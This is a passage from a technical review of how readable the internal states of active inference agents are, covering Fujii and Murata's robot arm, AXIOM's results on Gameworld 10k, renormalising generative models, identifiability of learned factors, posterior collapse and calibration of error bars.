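Inspecting a JEPA reveals less than inspecting the contrastive agent, because the JEPA's encoder outputs a single point with no variance. The proof assumes a small, fixed amount of noise around this point, but only to interpret the mathematics. Real JEPAs don't include this noise, and it doesn't indicate how certain the agent is of a particular state. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a variational version that learns beliefs as distributions, but presents it as a model of how beliefs change over time, not as a full active inference agent.

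### Slow states, fast states and abstract actions

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata kept the decoder and divided the state by timescale. Their robot arm worked at a table with a dish, a pan, a pot with a lid, and either a blue ball, a red ball, or both. With the lid on, the camera could not show whether the pot contained a ball.

The slow and fast parts of the state each have a memory and a random component. How quickly each memory changes depends on its time constant, which is 32 for the slow part and 4 for the fast part. In networks of this type, the slow memory typically moves 1/32 of the way towards its newly computed value at each step, and the fast memory 1/4 of the way. After ten steps, or two seconds of robot time, about 73 per cent of the original value remains in the slow memory and about 6 per cent in the fast one.

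The camera image enters only the fast part, and the slow part takes the fast memory as its observation. Each part has its own variational free energy. The loss also includes the error in reconstructing the camera image from the slow state alone, with the network filling in a likely fast state. This term pushes the slow state to record whatever persists in the image, such as where the balls are, and lets a person decode the slow state into an image.

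Fujii and Murata expected the slow state to track the positions of the balls and lid, and the fast state to hold more temporary information. Their evidence for this division is indirect. Images decoded from predicted slow states varied with the planned action, and plans based on those states often worked.

A separate action model reduces the number of possible plans. It compresses 50 motor commands, about ten seconds of movement, into a short list of numbers. It replaces this list with the closest of eight learned codes, then approximates the remaining difference with one of eight codes from a second set. Each of the 64 possible pairs of codes defines an abstract action, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan, and the action model can turn any pair back into motor commands.

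The abstract world model takes the current state and an abstract action and predicts the slow memory 50 steps later in a single pass. The robot computes the expected free energy of all 64 predicted outcomes and carries out the action with the lowest value. Evaluating all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds if the world model steps through every motor command.

The robot learned from demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. Fujii and Murata then ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid, each with a goal image. They compared the full system with two reduced versions and with a diffusion policy, a network that imitates demonstrations without a world model. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

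| Task | Full system | Single timescale | No abstract world model | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move red ball | 61.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| Move blue ball | 74.3 | 51.4 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Open lid | 75.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 25.0 |
| Close lid | 100.0 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| **All trials** | **70.7** | **51.2** | **37.2** | **24.4** |

The differences in the ball tasks are substantial, but a reduced version did better only at opening the lid, and by just one trial in twelve. The single-timescale version also used a different type of recurrent network, so its results don't isolate the effect of timescales.

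The robot scored low without the abstract world model, and the researchers conclude from this that abstracting actions was particularly important. But the robot still chose among movements decoded by the action model, and only the way it predicted their results changed, so the comparison is better evidence that predicting the outcome in one jump helped. This is slightly odd because the abstract world model learned from the ordinary world model's step-by-step predictions. Perhaps fitting many of these predictions averaged out some of their errors, but the paper does not test this.

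Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. In some trials, the gripper closed on nothing and the arm then moved as if putting a ball down. In one example, only a blue ball was on the table, but the decoded prediction showed red balls on both the dish and the pan. The planned action was to move a ball out of the pot, which nobody had demonstrated with an empty pot. A person who saw the decoded image could have noticed the mistake before the arm moved.

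The robot could also choose to look for information, but only after Fujii and Murata manually lowered its preference precision from 100 to 0.0001. They closed the pot's lid and compared the expected free energy of two actions, moving the blue ball to its goal and opening the lid. Moving the ball had the lower expected free energy at the original precision, and opening the lid did at the reduced one. They did not test whether looking inside helped the robot complete a task.

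On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tasks with drawers, sliders and lights, the system succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials overall and the diffusion policy in 34.8 per cent. The system succeeded with drawers 93.8 per cent of the time but never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6 per cent of trials. The paper does not explain this failure, but the bulb may change too few pixels to affect either the state or the comparison with the goal image.

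Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, build a higher level that is easier to interpret. For every pair of low-level states, their agent estimates how often it will visit one after starting from the other. It then groups states that tend to lead to the same places. In a nine-by-nine grid with five rooms, this produced one "macro state" for each room, and the agent learned "macro actions" that took it from one room to the next. A person can see what these groups mean by drawing them on a map.

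This is possible because the low-level states already have meanings. The agent learns its transitions by counting, and in two of the tasks it observes its true state directly. In a third task the observations are noisy, but the agent's model includes the correct noise level. The method builds a readable hierarchy on top of known states but does not address how to obtain such states from images.

### Separate numbers for shape and pose

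A more direct approach is to decide in advance which numbers in the state should represent what. Ferraro, Van de Maele and colleagues (2022) did this in *Disentangling Shape and Pose for Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models* for an agent that moves a camera around a single object. They reserved 8 of the state's 24 numbers for the object's pose and the other 16 for its shape. They trained a separate model for each of four categories (bottles, cans, mugs and bowls), using 15 objects from each, and tested each model on objects that were not in its training data.

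Two features of the design enforce the split between pose and shape. First, the transition network receives only the pose numbers and the camera movement, so anything that changes as the camera moves has to be in the pose numbers for the agent to predict it. Second, during training, the researchers randomly swapped the shape numbers of two objects while keeping the pose numbers the same. The decoder receives both groups, so any shape information in the pose numbers would conflict with the swapped shape numbers and make the decoded image worse.

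To test whether the model had separated pose from shape, Ferraro and colleagues encoded 50 objects in the same pose, and then one object in 50 poses. With perfect disentanglement, the pose numbers would stay constant in the first set of images and the shape numbers in the second. The same architecture came close to this for bottles and cans, but for mugs and bowls both groups of numbers changed in both sets. A number that the designers call "pose" may therefore still depend on shape.

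Prediction errors gave little indication of this. For bottles, the mean squared error of predictions one step ahead was 0.480 with the split state and 0.471 with an ordinary variational autoencoder whose numbers were thoroughly mixed. A third model received the true camera viewpoint as a separate input, so its state did not need to record the pose, but the state still varied with the pose.

The agents then had to find the viewpoint shown in an image of a different object from the same category. The split state produced lower errors than the ordinary autoencoder for bottles (0.056 against 0.070) and cans (0.049 against 0.061), and about the same errors for mugs and bowls. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that better disentanglement leads to better performance. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they cover only four categories, and neither improvement was statistically significant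 (p = 0.167 and 0.220).

### Positions a person can read

*Object-Centric Scene Representations using Active Inference* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2023) separates identity, pose and position in scenes with up to five household objects on a table. Each type of object has its own network, so identity needs no learned code. The network estimates whether the object is present, isolates it from the rest of the image, and encodes its pose. The networks learned to isolate objects by training on images in which the correct outlines were known.

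The agent calculates the object's position from its location and size in the image and the known position of the camera, so it does not learn a code for position either. Its belief is a set of possible positions in room coordinates, which a person can plot and compare with the real table. If an object does not appear in the image, the agent lowers the probability of the positions the camera can see. Only the pose is still represented by learned numbers without labels.

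The agent's preferences also use these factors. It extracts the target's identity, size and pose from a goal image and looks for a viewpoint that matches them. Like Mazzaglia and colleagues, the researchers considered comparing pixels less meaningful. Over 500 scenes, the agent reached the target viewpoint 69 per cent of the time. An agent based on PoseCNN, a supervised pose-estimation network that also received depth information, succeeded in 16.2 per cent of scenes. When the researchers gave the PoseCNN agent the same kind of position belief and drive to search, its success rate rose to 28.4 per cent. Searching for information therefore explained some of the advantage, but most of it came from other parts of the system, including its object models.

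The success rate ranged from 84 per cent for a coffee can to 46 per cent for a soup can, whose model was less accurate. Van de Maele and colleagues say the main limitation is that the system needs a separate network for each type of object. The system also assumes that objects do not move.

Object slots avoid the need for a separate network for each object type, because each slot is a list of numbers that should describe one object of any type. AXIOM, an active inference agent built without neural networks, uses slots, as do some neural world models outside active inference. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) measures how well a model's slots separate the objects in a video, and gives more weight to whether a slot stays with the same object over time than to how neatly it outlines the object in each frame. If a model scores well, a person can tell which object a slot describes, but not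 which of the slot's numbers encodes the object's position.

Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026) combined a labelled state with an unlabelled one in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*. Their agent moves a one-kilogram mass along a simulated beam and tries to bend the beam as much as possible. The beam is clamped at the left end, the right end or both, and the clamping changes at random. Readings from three noisy sensors pass through a recurrent network with fixed, untrained weights. The system sorts the network's outputs into clusters, which a discrete active inference agent uses as observations.

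One part of the hidden state is the position of the mass, which has ten values defined by the designers. The other is the "context", which has a number of slots with no assigned meanings. The agent learns how each context relates to the sensor readings while it moves the mass. Torzoni and colleagues scored its beliefs about the context against the true supports over 100 simulated runs. The position of the mass is readable from the start, but someone has to compare a context slot with the true supports to interpret it. The true supports are always known in a simulator, but an engineer would have to inspect them on a real structure.

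## Models built from explicit variables instead of neural networks

After a neural agent is trained, researchers have to work out what each number in its state encodes, even if the designers reserved that number for position or shape. To avoid this, some researchers build the agent's model from clusters, tables and linear equations whose variables have a meaning from the start. The data determine how many clusters or states the model needs. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, also called AXIOM, that learns simple video games from their pixels without a neural network.

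### One frame of a game

In Impact, one of these games, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each frame is 210 by 160 pixels. AXIOM represents each pixel with five numbers, three for colour and two for position, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1.

The first part of the model, the slot mixture model, sorts these 33,600 pixels into objects. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, and here each cluster is a slot for one object. Each slot is a Gaussian centred on the object's position and colour, with a width that represents its size. A white pixel near the middle of a white ball almost certainly belongs to the ball's slot, because the slots for the red bricks predict the wrong colour. AXIOM then updates its estimate of the ball's position by combining the pixels in the slot with the position it predicted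 from the previous frame.

Ten continuous numbers describe each object: two for position, three for colour, two for velocity, two for size, and a counter for how long the object has been out of sight. Because fixed matrices link the pixels to the entries for position, colour and size, learning cannot spread position across several entries or mix it with colour, as can happen in an autoencoder. A second mixture, the identity mixture model, groups objects of similar colour and size into types, so that what the agent learns about one brick applies to the others.

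The transition mixture model is a library of motion patterns shared by all objects. Each pattern is a linear function of an object's own state. Suppose the ball is at (0.20, −0.80) and moves by (0.03, −0.05) per frame, where the negative second number means it is moving down. The pattern for free flight adds the velocity to the position, giving (0.23, −0.85). A pattern for bouncing reverses the vertical velocity first, giving (0.23, −0.75).

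AXIOM chooses between the patterns using its recurrent mixture model, which links objects, actions and rewards. Each cluster in this model represents a kind of situation, described by an object's position and velocity, the displacement to the nearest object, the types of both objects, the player's action, the motion pattern that followed and the reward. One cluster might contain cases where the ball was just above the paddle and bounced, and another might contain cases where the ball reached the bottom with no paddle nearby and the player lost a point. To predict the next frame, AXIOM weights each cluster by how well it fits the current situation. If a cluster in which the ball always bounced gets a weight of 0.9 and one in which it never did gets 0.1, the predicted probability of a bounce is 0.9.

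The agent plans by repeating this prediction for 32 steps. It simulates 512 action sequences three times each, then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. Heins and colleagues scored each sequence by its expected reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about the recurrent mixture.

### Adding and merging components

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. AXIOM calculates the log probability density of a new data point under every existing component and compares the highest value with a threshold. With a threshold of −10, a point whose highest value is −4 joins the component that produced that value. A point whose highest value is −25 gets a new component centred on itself. The researchers capped the mixtures at 32 slots, 32 object types, 500 motion patterns and 5,000 clusters of situations.

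Unlike a neural agent that trains on stored batches, AXIOM processes each frame once and in order. It first assigns the new data to components while keeping their parameters fixed. It then updates the parameters with the formula

η_t = (1 − ρ)η_{t−1} + ρ(η_0 + T)

Here η contains the numbers that define the agent's belief about a component, η_0 is their value under the prior, and ρ is a learning rate. T contains totals from the new data, such as how many points the component received and the sum of their values. The update works because each belief keeps the same mathematical form afterward, as the Dirichlet counts for the door did. The formula, which the paper calls a natural-gradient step, amounts to a weighted average and needs no backpropagation. The exception is motion patterns, which never change once AXIOM has created them.

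These updates lower variational free energy under a mean-field approximation, which tends to make beliefs too confident even when the model's variables are explicit.

If the model only grew, it would store many separate events and generalise poorly. Suppose the player misses the ball once at a horizontal position of −0.4 and once at 0.3, and AXIOM creates a cluster for each. Neither cluster helps much in predicting the result of a miss at 0. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore looks for pairs of clusters in the recurrent mixture that it can merge, using a form of Bayesian model reduction. It adds their totals and keeps the merged cluster if the model predicts rewards and motion patterns at least as well as before. The merged cluster covers the whole range from −0.4 to 0.3, so the agent predicts that a miss at 0 will also lose a point.

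AXIOM tests each merger on data generated by the model itself. The test can show that merging preserves the model's existing predictions, but not that those predictions are right, so an incorrect generalisation can be detected only from later frames.

### Results on Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues also created the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, with help from a large language model. Its ten games have single-colour shapes, two to five possible actions, and rewards of +1 and −1. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a member of the Dreamer family, and BBF, a reinforcement learning method that learns quickly without a world model. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps. The table shows the total reward, averaged over ten runs, and includes two versions of AXIOM, each with a part removed.

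| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce (table tennis) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
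| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact (break bricks) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

The full version of AXIOM scored higher than both baselines in six games, tied with the better one in Aviate and Jump, and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper's figures for Cross and Drive contradict its statement that AXIOM's reward was "higher, or on par" in every game. In Impact, AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 is small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 45 and 83. The differences in Gold and Hunt are much too large for such variation to explain.

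The researchers gave the baselines, BBF and DreamerV3, 100,000 steps in Hunt and Gold. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched the score AXIOM had reached after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

AXIOM's model was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds per step, against 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning took AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds, and BBF does not plan. The paper reports that AXIOM and BBF each needed about 30 minutes per game and DreamerV3 two and a half hours. The time per step implies about 90 minutes for AXIOM when it plans with 512 action sequences, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 30 minutes.

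Merging mattered most in the games Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and has to apply what it learned in one place to others. Without merging, AXIOM's scores in these games fell by about three-quarters.

Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of these differences are within the variation between runs. Collisions are informative when the agent has seen few of them, so an agent that values information seeks them out and loses points. In Cross, the version without information gain had the best score of all (−7), but only because it stopped trying to cross the road after its first few collisions, having learned very little about the game.

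The model also did better when Heins and colleagues set by hand a fixed distance at which two objects can interact, tuned to the game. This version scored −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive, better than both baselines.

### What a person can read from the model

A person can read each object's position, velocity, colour and size directly from a trained AXIOM model. They can also draw the agent's imagined future on the screen as a path for each object, or plot the clusters of situations and colour them by expected reward. In the game Impact, the plot shows a cluster with negative reward at the bottom of the screen, where the paddle misses the ball.

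The plots can also help explain failures. Unlike a total score, they show that the agent that gave up in Cross had collided with cars in the lowest lanes and had no experience of the lanes beyond.

Readable variables let people inspect how a model classifies an object, but the classification can be wrong. In one experiment, researchers changed the colour of every object halfway through training. In the game Explode, where the player catches bombs dropped by a moving bomber, AXIOM then assigned the bomber to the type it had previously used for the player and created new types for the player and the bombs. The agent's performance dropped, then recovered as it learned how the new types behave. During this period, the bomber's type was readable but incorrectly identified it as the player.

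Because the researchers knew which entries contained colour, they could exclude those entries when the model inferred an object's type. The model then assigned the player, bomber and bombs to their original types again, and the drop in performance disappeared. The same change made no difference in Fruits or Hunt, where objects to collect and objects to avoid have the same shape. The recovery is better evidence than a plot because it shows that the variable affects behaviour in the way its label suggests. With a neural agent, the researchers would first have had to find where the state represented colour.

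An agent's behaviour can be hard to follow even when the parts of its model are readable. A single cluster is simple to interpret, but a prediction can average over many clusters, and a decision depends on hundreds of simulated futures.

### What the designers built in

AXIOM learns how many objects, object types and motion patterns a game contains, but its designers decided what counts as an object. The model represents each object as a slot with one average colour and a simple extent in two directions. This suits Gameworld's plain shapes, but a striped ball or a mug in uneven light would not fit one slot well. The designers assumed that objects move in straight segments or other simple linear patterns, and that each object interacts only with its nearest neighbour within a set radius. They also set the probability that a visible object disappears in the next frame at 1 per cent.

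These assumptions are much of the reason the model is readable and learns quickly. DreamerV3 and BBF start without them, so the agents in the benchmark differ in prior knowledge as well as learning method. The benchmark's games also fit AXIOM's assumptions. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built these assumptions in by hand and have tested the agent only on simple objects such as single-colour polygons. They leave Atari and Minecraft to future work.

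### Tables that grow into a hierarchy

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that makes fewer assumptions about objects. Its renormalising generative models consist of probability tables, like those in hand-built discrete agents, stacked in levels. They are named after the renormalisation group in physics, a method for describing a system at a coarser scale while keeping the properties of interest.

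Suppose the data are black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels. The first level could divide the 64 pixels into 16 groups of four, and each pattern found in a group becomes one of that group's possible states. The second level takes the state of each group in an image as its data and combines the 16 groups into four larger ones. At the third level, a single state describes the whole image. Each table gives the probability of the states below, given a state above.

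The same construction works over time. Each level also has variables called paths, which select the rule by which its states change. A state at a higher level sets both the starting state and the path of the level below, so a single higher-level state can represent a whole sequence, such as a phrase of birdsong.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the method with handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, music and Atari-like games. In the digit model, low-level states represent what appears at each place in the image, and the top-level states correspond to digits. Anyone can trace a high-level state through the tables to the pixels it predicts. But the intermediate states have no names, so a person has to work out what they stand for. AXIOM's variables are easier to interpret because their meaning is fixed in advance.

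The paper deliberately omits benchmark comparisons, on the grounds that the aim in active inference is to maximise model evidence. It also claims that the methods generally need less data than existing machine learning, which it calls "self-evident", but readers cannot check this without comparisons.

*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method in Python because the original was difficult to reproduce, with compact mathematics and many details that appeared only in specialised MATLAB code. The paper reports that the published equations and the original code update beliefs differently. The equations average the logarithms of uncertain probabilities, while the code takes the logarithm of the average. This difference changed the belief about the door in the earlier example when counts were low. Anyone checking the agent's beliefs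 against the published equations would therefore get different numbers, even though every table is readable.

Zaghw and colleagues also explain that, before adding an observation to its counts, the agent compares its model with and without the update. It favours the version in which observations reveal more about states and predicted outcomes better fit its preferences. If the update makes this score worse by 1 nat, and the precision of the choice is 1, the agent adds only 0.27 of the usual count. An accurate observation may therefore have little effect on the model, and the agent can be slow to learn about outcomes it does not prefer.

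### Agents as networks of messages

De Vries proposes using factor graphs, a third kind of explicit model, for robots with limited time and power. A factor graph is a diagram of a probability model in which each node represents one factor of the joint distribution and each connection represents a variable. The nodes send each other messages, which are probability distributions, and an agent computes its belief about a variable by multiplying the messages that meet on that variable's connection. For the block on the table, multiplying the message from the model's expectation by the one from the camera gives the same estimate the robot reached earlier using prediction errors.

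In reactive message passing, a node responds when new information arrives, without a central schedule. If a robot turns off its camera to save power, it can still use the model's expectation, which has a larger variance. De Vries argues that such an agent can stop computing at any time and still have a usable answer, lose accuracy gradually as resources run short, and change the graph as objects come and go.

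A person can inspect each variable and see which messages changed it. But the graph needs predefined variables, and the method does not by itself turn camera images into objects. The paper argues for an architecture but presents no benchmark comparisons, so its claims about robots in difficult conditions still need testing.

### Readable variables and richer scenes

Of these three approaches, AXIOM provides the best evidence that an agent can learn from pixels and keep its variables readable, but that evidence comes from ten games with very simple graphics. In those games, doing without neural networks had little downside, and the built-in assumptions may even have helped. Real scenes have texture, shadows and overlapping objects, which AXIOM's current description of an object can't represent well.

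One possible solution is to use a neural network to find the objects and explicit variables for everything after that. Van de Maele and colleagues' camera agent worked somewhat like this with household objects, and people could read its beliefs about position. With this design, a person could inspect how the model represents the objects' motion and interactions, but would have to test separately whether the network had identified the objects correctly.

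The AXIOM results also need independent confirmation, because one company, VERSES, developed both the agent and the benchmark. The code for both is public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments or add more complex games.

On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development, which included AXIOM. In the announcement, the company cited limited capital, capital market conditions, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue, and did not comment on AXIOM's scientific merits. Its chief executive said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. The company also accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer and gave no reason for it.

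Zaghw and colleagues published their reconstruction of renormalising models two months later, with an open implementation intended for future tests on machine learning benchmarks. The implementation makes the method easier to check, but the reconstruction is not an independent replication, because Friston and Da Costa co-wrote both it and the original paper.

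## Whether low free energy means an accurate picture of the environment

Suppose the robot at the table has trained until its free energy is low and no longer falling. Its beliefs now fit its model, and its model fits the images it has collected. Its learned state could still mix position with lighting, leave out the block, have error bars that are too narrow, or be accurate only for images and actions like those in its training.

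### Different states that explain the same images

Take a linear Gaussian model whose hidden state has two independent numbers, the block's position p and the lamp's brightness b, each with the prior N(0, 1). The decoder multiplies the state by a matrix W and adds noise with variance σ²:

o = Ws + noise

Under this model, images follow the distribution N(0, WWᵀ + σ²I). Now rotate the state with a matrix R, so that s′ = Rs, and let the decoder reverse the rotation first, so that W′ = WRᵀ. A rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian, and

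W′W′ᵀ = WRᵀRWᵀ = WWᵀ

Every image therefore has exactly the same probability, and the same surprise, as before.

With a rotation of 45 degrees, the new numbers are (p − b)/√2 and (p + b)/√2. A position p of 1.0 and a brightness b of 0.4 become 0.42 and 0.99. If someone moves the block to 1.5 and leaves the lamp alone, both numbers change, to 0.78 and 1.34. Neither number is the position, but someone who knew the rotation could recover the position exactly from the two together.

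Free energy also stays the same if the approximate posterior can be any Gaussian. Deep agents usually treat the numbers in the state as independent, which can make free energy differ between the original and rotated models. Suppose that, after an image, the exact posterior for position and brightness is uncorrelated, with variances of 0.1 and 0.4. In the rotated model, both numbers have a variance of 0.25 and are correlated. Even the best approximation that treats them as independent then has a free energy 0.22 nats higher than in the original model. In this comparison, free energy is lower for whichever axes make the posterior uncorrelated. If a bright patch could mean either a nearer block or a brighter lamp, position and brightness are correlated in the posterior, and free energy may be lower for a model whose numbers mix the two.

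Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that every deep model of this type has the problem if its prior is the same for all observations. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show that for any prior with two or more independent numbers, infinitely many transformations leave the prior unchanged but make every new number depend on every old one. So for each perfectly disentangled model, there is a completely entangled one that assigns the same probability to any given image, and no method that uses only images can tell the two models apart. This result applies to arbitrary models and data. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, but the method then relies on assumptions about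 both the model and the data.

They also tested whether existing methods make good enough assumptions in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, including dSprites, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without the true factors. Finding a number that neatly tracks position in one trained agent is therefore weak evidence that its training method produces such numbers.

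A rotated state is harder for a person to read, but it need not harm the agent, because the decoder and transition network can rotate with it. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that planning with a rotated state gives the same actions at the same cost, provided the cost function does not depend on the rotation.

### How actions can separate the factors

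The images in Locatello and colleagues' study had no order in time, and no agent acted on what they showed. A deep active inference agent has more information to learn from, because its prior changes with the previous state and action.

Suppose that pushing the block leaves its position uncertain (variance 0.4) and the brightness nearly known (variance 0.1), and that turning a dimmer switch does the reverse. In the rotated model, the two numbers would have a covariance of 0.15 after a push and −0.15 after a turn. A transition network that treats the numbers as independent cannot predict either covariance, so the rotated model now fits the data worse.

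Khemakhem and colleagues prove a version of this idea. If the prior depends on something the learner observes, such as the time or earlier data, and varies enough with it, training can recover the true factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Changing only the means of the prior is generally not enough. Their method minimises the same bound as a variational autoencoder, so its loss is close to that of a deep active inference agent. It builds on *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, in which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and time from shuffled ones.

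Other methods use interventions. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on image sequences, using a record of which factors had been altered at each step, and recovered factors such as an object's three-dimensional rotation. A later method, BISCUIT, needs only the action taken instead of this record, and learns which factors the action affects. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), BISCUIT requires at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions for n factors, or five for ten factors.

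Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove a similar result for JEPAs, which have no decoder. Their theorem requires 2n + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects for n factors, or 21 for ten factors, but assumes less about what the actions do. They also show that a state can keep all the information needed for prediction, and have a transition model that matches it exactly, but still mix the factors. Their loss rewards accurate prediction and high entropy, so the theorem does not necessarily apply to free energy. The theorem also assumes that each image completely determines the state, which is false when a box hides the block.

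The agent's behaviour determines whether its data meet such conditions. Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA, a JEPA trained with the SIGReg regulariser, recovers Gaussian factors up to a rotation. They then trained it on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian random process, a linear function of the true angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the learned state. When the arm was pursuing goals, such a function explained at most 50 per cent. The learned states still contained much of the information about the angles, since at the best setting a linear readout of each angle scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The goal-directed data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

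If the recorded actions vary too little, they can also hide a model's errors about what actions do. Suppose the block's next position is its current position plus the robot's push, and the robot always pushes it halfway back to the centre. A model in which pushes do nothing and blocks drift halfway back by themselves predicts every recorded outcome perfectly. If the pushes vary around this habit with a variance of 0.01, the wrong model has a mean squared error of only 0.01. For a push that differs from the habit by 1, the squared error is 1, a hundred times as large. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that this amplification can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the direction where actions vary least. Their proof, like Liu and colleagues', concerns a JEPA loss, but the example applies to any model trained on actions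 the robot chose.

An engineer can therefore make the state easier to recover by having the robot take varied actions and recording them. Expected free energy may help by rewarding novelty, at least until the robot settles into a routine.

### Numbers that carry no information

In posterior collapse, the belief about some or all of the state stays equal to the prior whatever the agent observes. This happens in the door model that gave light a probability of 0.55 whether the door was open or closed.

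Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) show in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that collapse can happen without neural networks or approximate inference, which people often blame for it. They prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the probability of the data is the same for every value of the state. In one example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the state has two possible values. One solution assigns a value to each cluster. In another, both values generate the whole data set, so the state carries no information about which cluster a point came from. Both solutions give the data the highest possible probability, so with exact inference they have the same free energy. Which one the agent reaches depends only on the starting weights or the details of training.

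Approximate inference can add to the problem. Wang and colleagues note that a very restricted belief may collapse even when the exact posterior would not. The collapse can then spread to the model, as it did for the agent whose belief about the door was stuck at 0.5.

An engineer can check a standard variational autoencoder for collapse by computing the KL term for each number in the state. A number whose KL is zero for every image carries no information. In an agent with a transition network, the KL can also be zero because the network already predicted the number correctly. For example, if the lamp never changes during an episode, the network can predict its brightness perfectly after the first image, so later images add nothing even though the state records the brightness correctly. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by changing the number by hand and checking whether the decoded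 image changes.

Many remedies for collapse change the loss or the training schedule, but Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting model may no longer be the one that best fits the data. They keep the usual loss and build the decoder from functions that never map two different states to the same distribution over images, which rules out exact collapse. Such a decoder can still depend very weakly on one of the numbers in the state, and the numbers it does use can still each mix several properties of the environment.

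### Error bars that are too narrow

Even an encoder that uses the image may output the wrong belief. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the difference between surprise and free energy into two parts. The approximation gap is the difference that remains when the agent uses the best belief of the permitted shape. The amortisation gap is the further increase in free energy from using the encoder's output instead of that best belief.

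In the earlier example with the camera reading of 26 centimetres, the exact posterior had a mean of 24.8 and a variance of 0.8. An encoder that output the correct variance but a mean of 24.0 would have an amortisation gap of 0.4 nats. Its approximation gap would be zero, because the posterior is Gaussian. In the rotated model of position and brightness, the whole gap of 0.22 nats was an approximation gap, which no encoder restricted to treating its numbers as independent could remove.

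Amortisation is a particular problem when the encoder receives only the current image, as in Fountas and colleagues' agent, because it must then output the same belief for the same image whatever happened before. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) describes both gaps in sequence models, whose encoders differ in how much of the sequence they receive.

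Accounts of the early evidence differ on the relative size of the two gaps. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes most of the total to amortisation, while *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) reports that both gaps contribute significantly. The tutorial recommends more flexible beliefs to reduce the approximation gap. To reduce the amortisation gap, it suggests improving the encoder's output with a few further steps for each input. *Amortized Inference Regularization* warns that a more powerful encoder may not help, because it can overfit the training set, and proposes limiting the encoder's capacity.

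An engineer can't work out from a gap in nats how wrong the error bars are. In the rotated example, each number has a true posterior variance of 0.25, but the best belief that treats the numbers as independent gives each a variance of 0.16. A 95 per cent interval based on that belief contains the true value only 88 per cent of the time.

To test calibration, an engineer checks such percentages against known answers. For the robot, the engineer measures the block's true position in several thousand scenes not used in training. If the state has no labelled position, the engineer first trains a readout from state to position, then draws many states from each belief and measures the spread of the readout's outputs. About half the true positions should fall inside the 50 per cent intervals and about 95 per cent inside the 95 per cent intervals. The engineer can also divide each squared error by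 the variance the robot reported and check that the average is 1. In the rotated example it would be about 1.56, and multiplying all the variances by 1.56 would correct the intervals.

A bad result could come from the encoder, the model or the readout. To test the encoder alone, the engineer can draw states from the model's prior, use the decoder to generate an image from each, and check whether the encoder's intervals contain the states that produced the images. An encoder can pass this test and still be wrong about the real table if the model is wrong.

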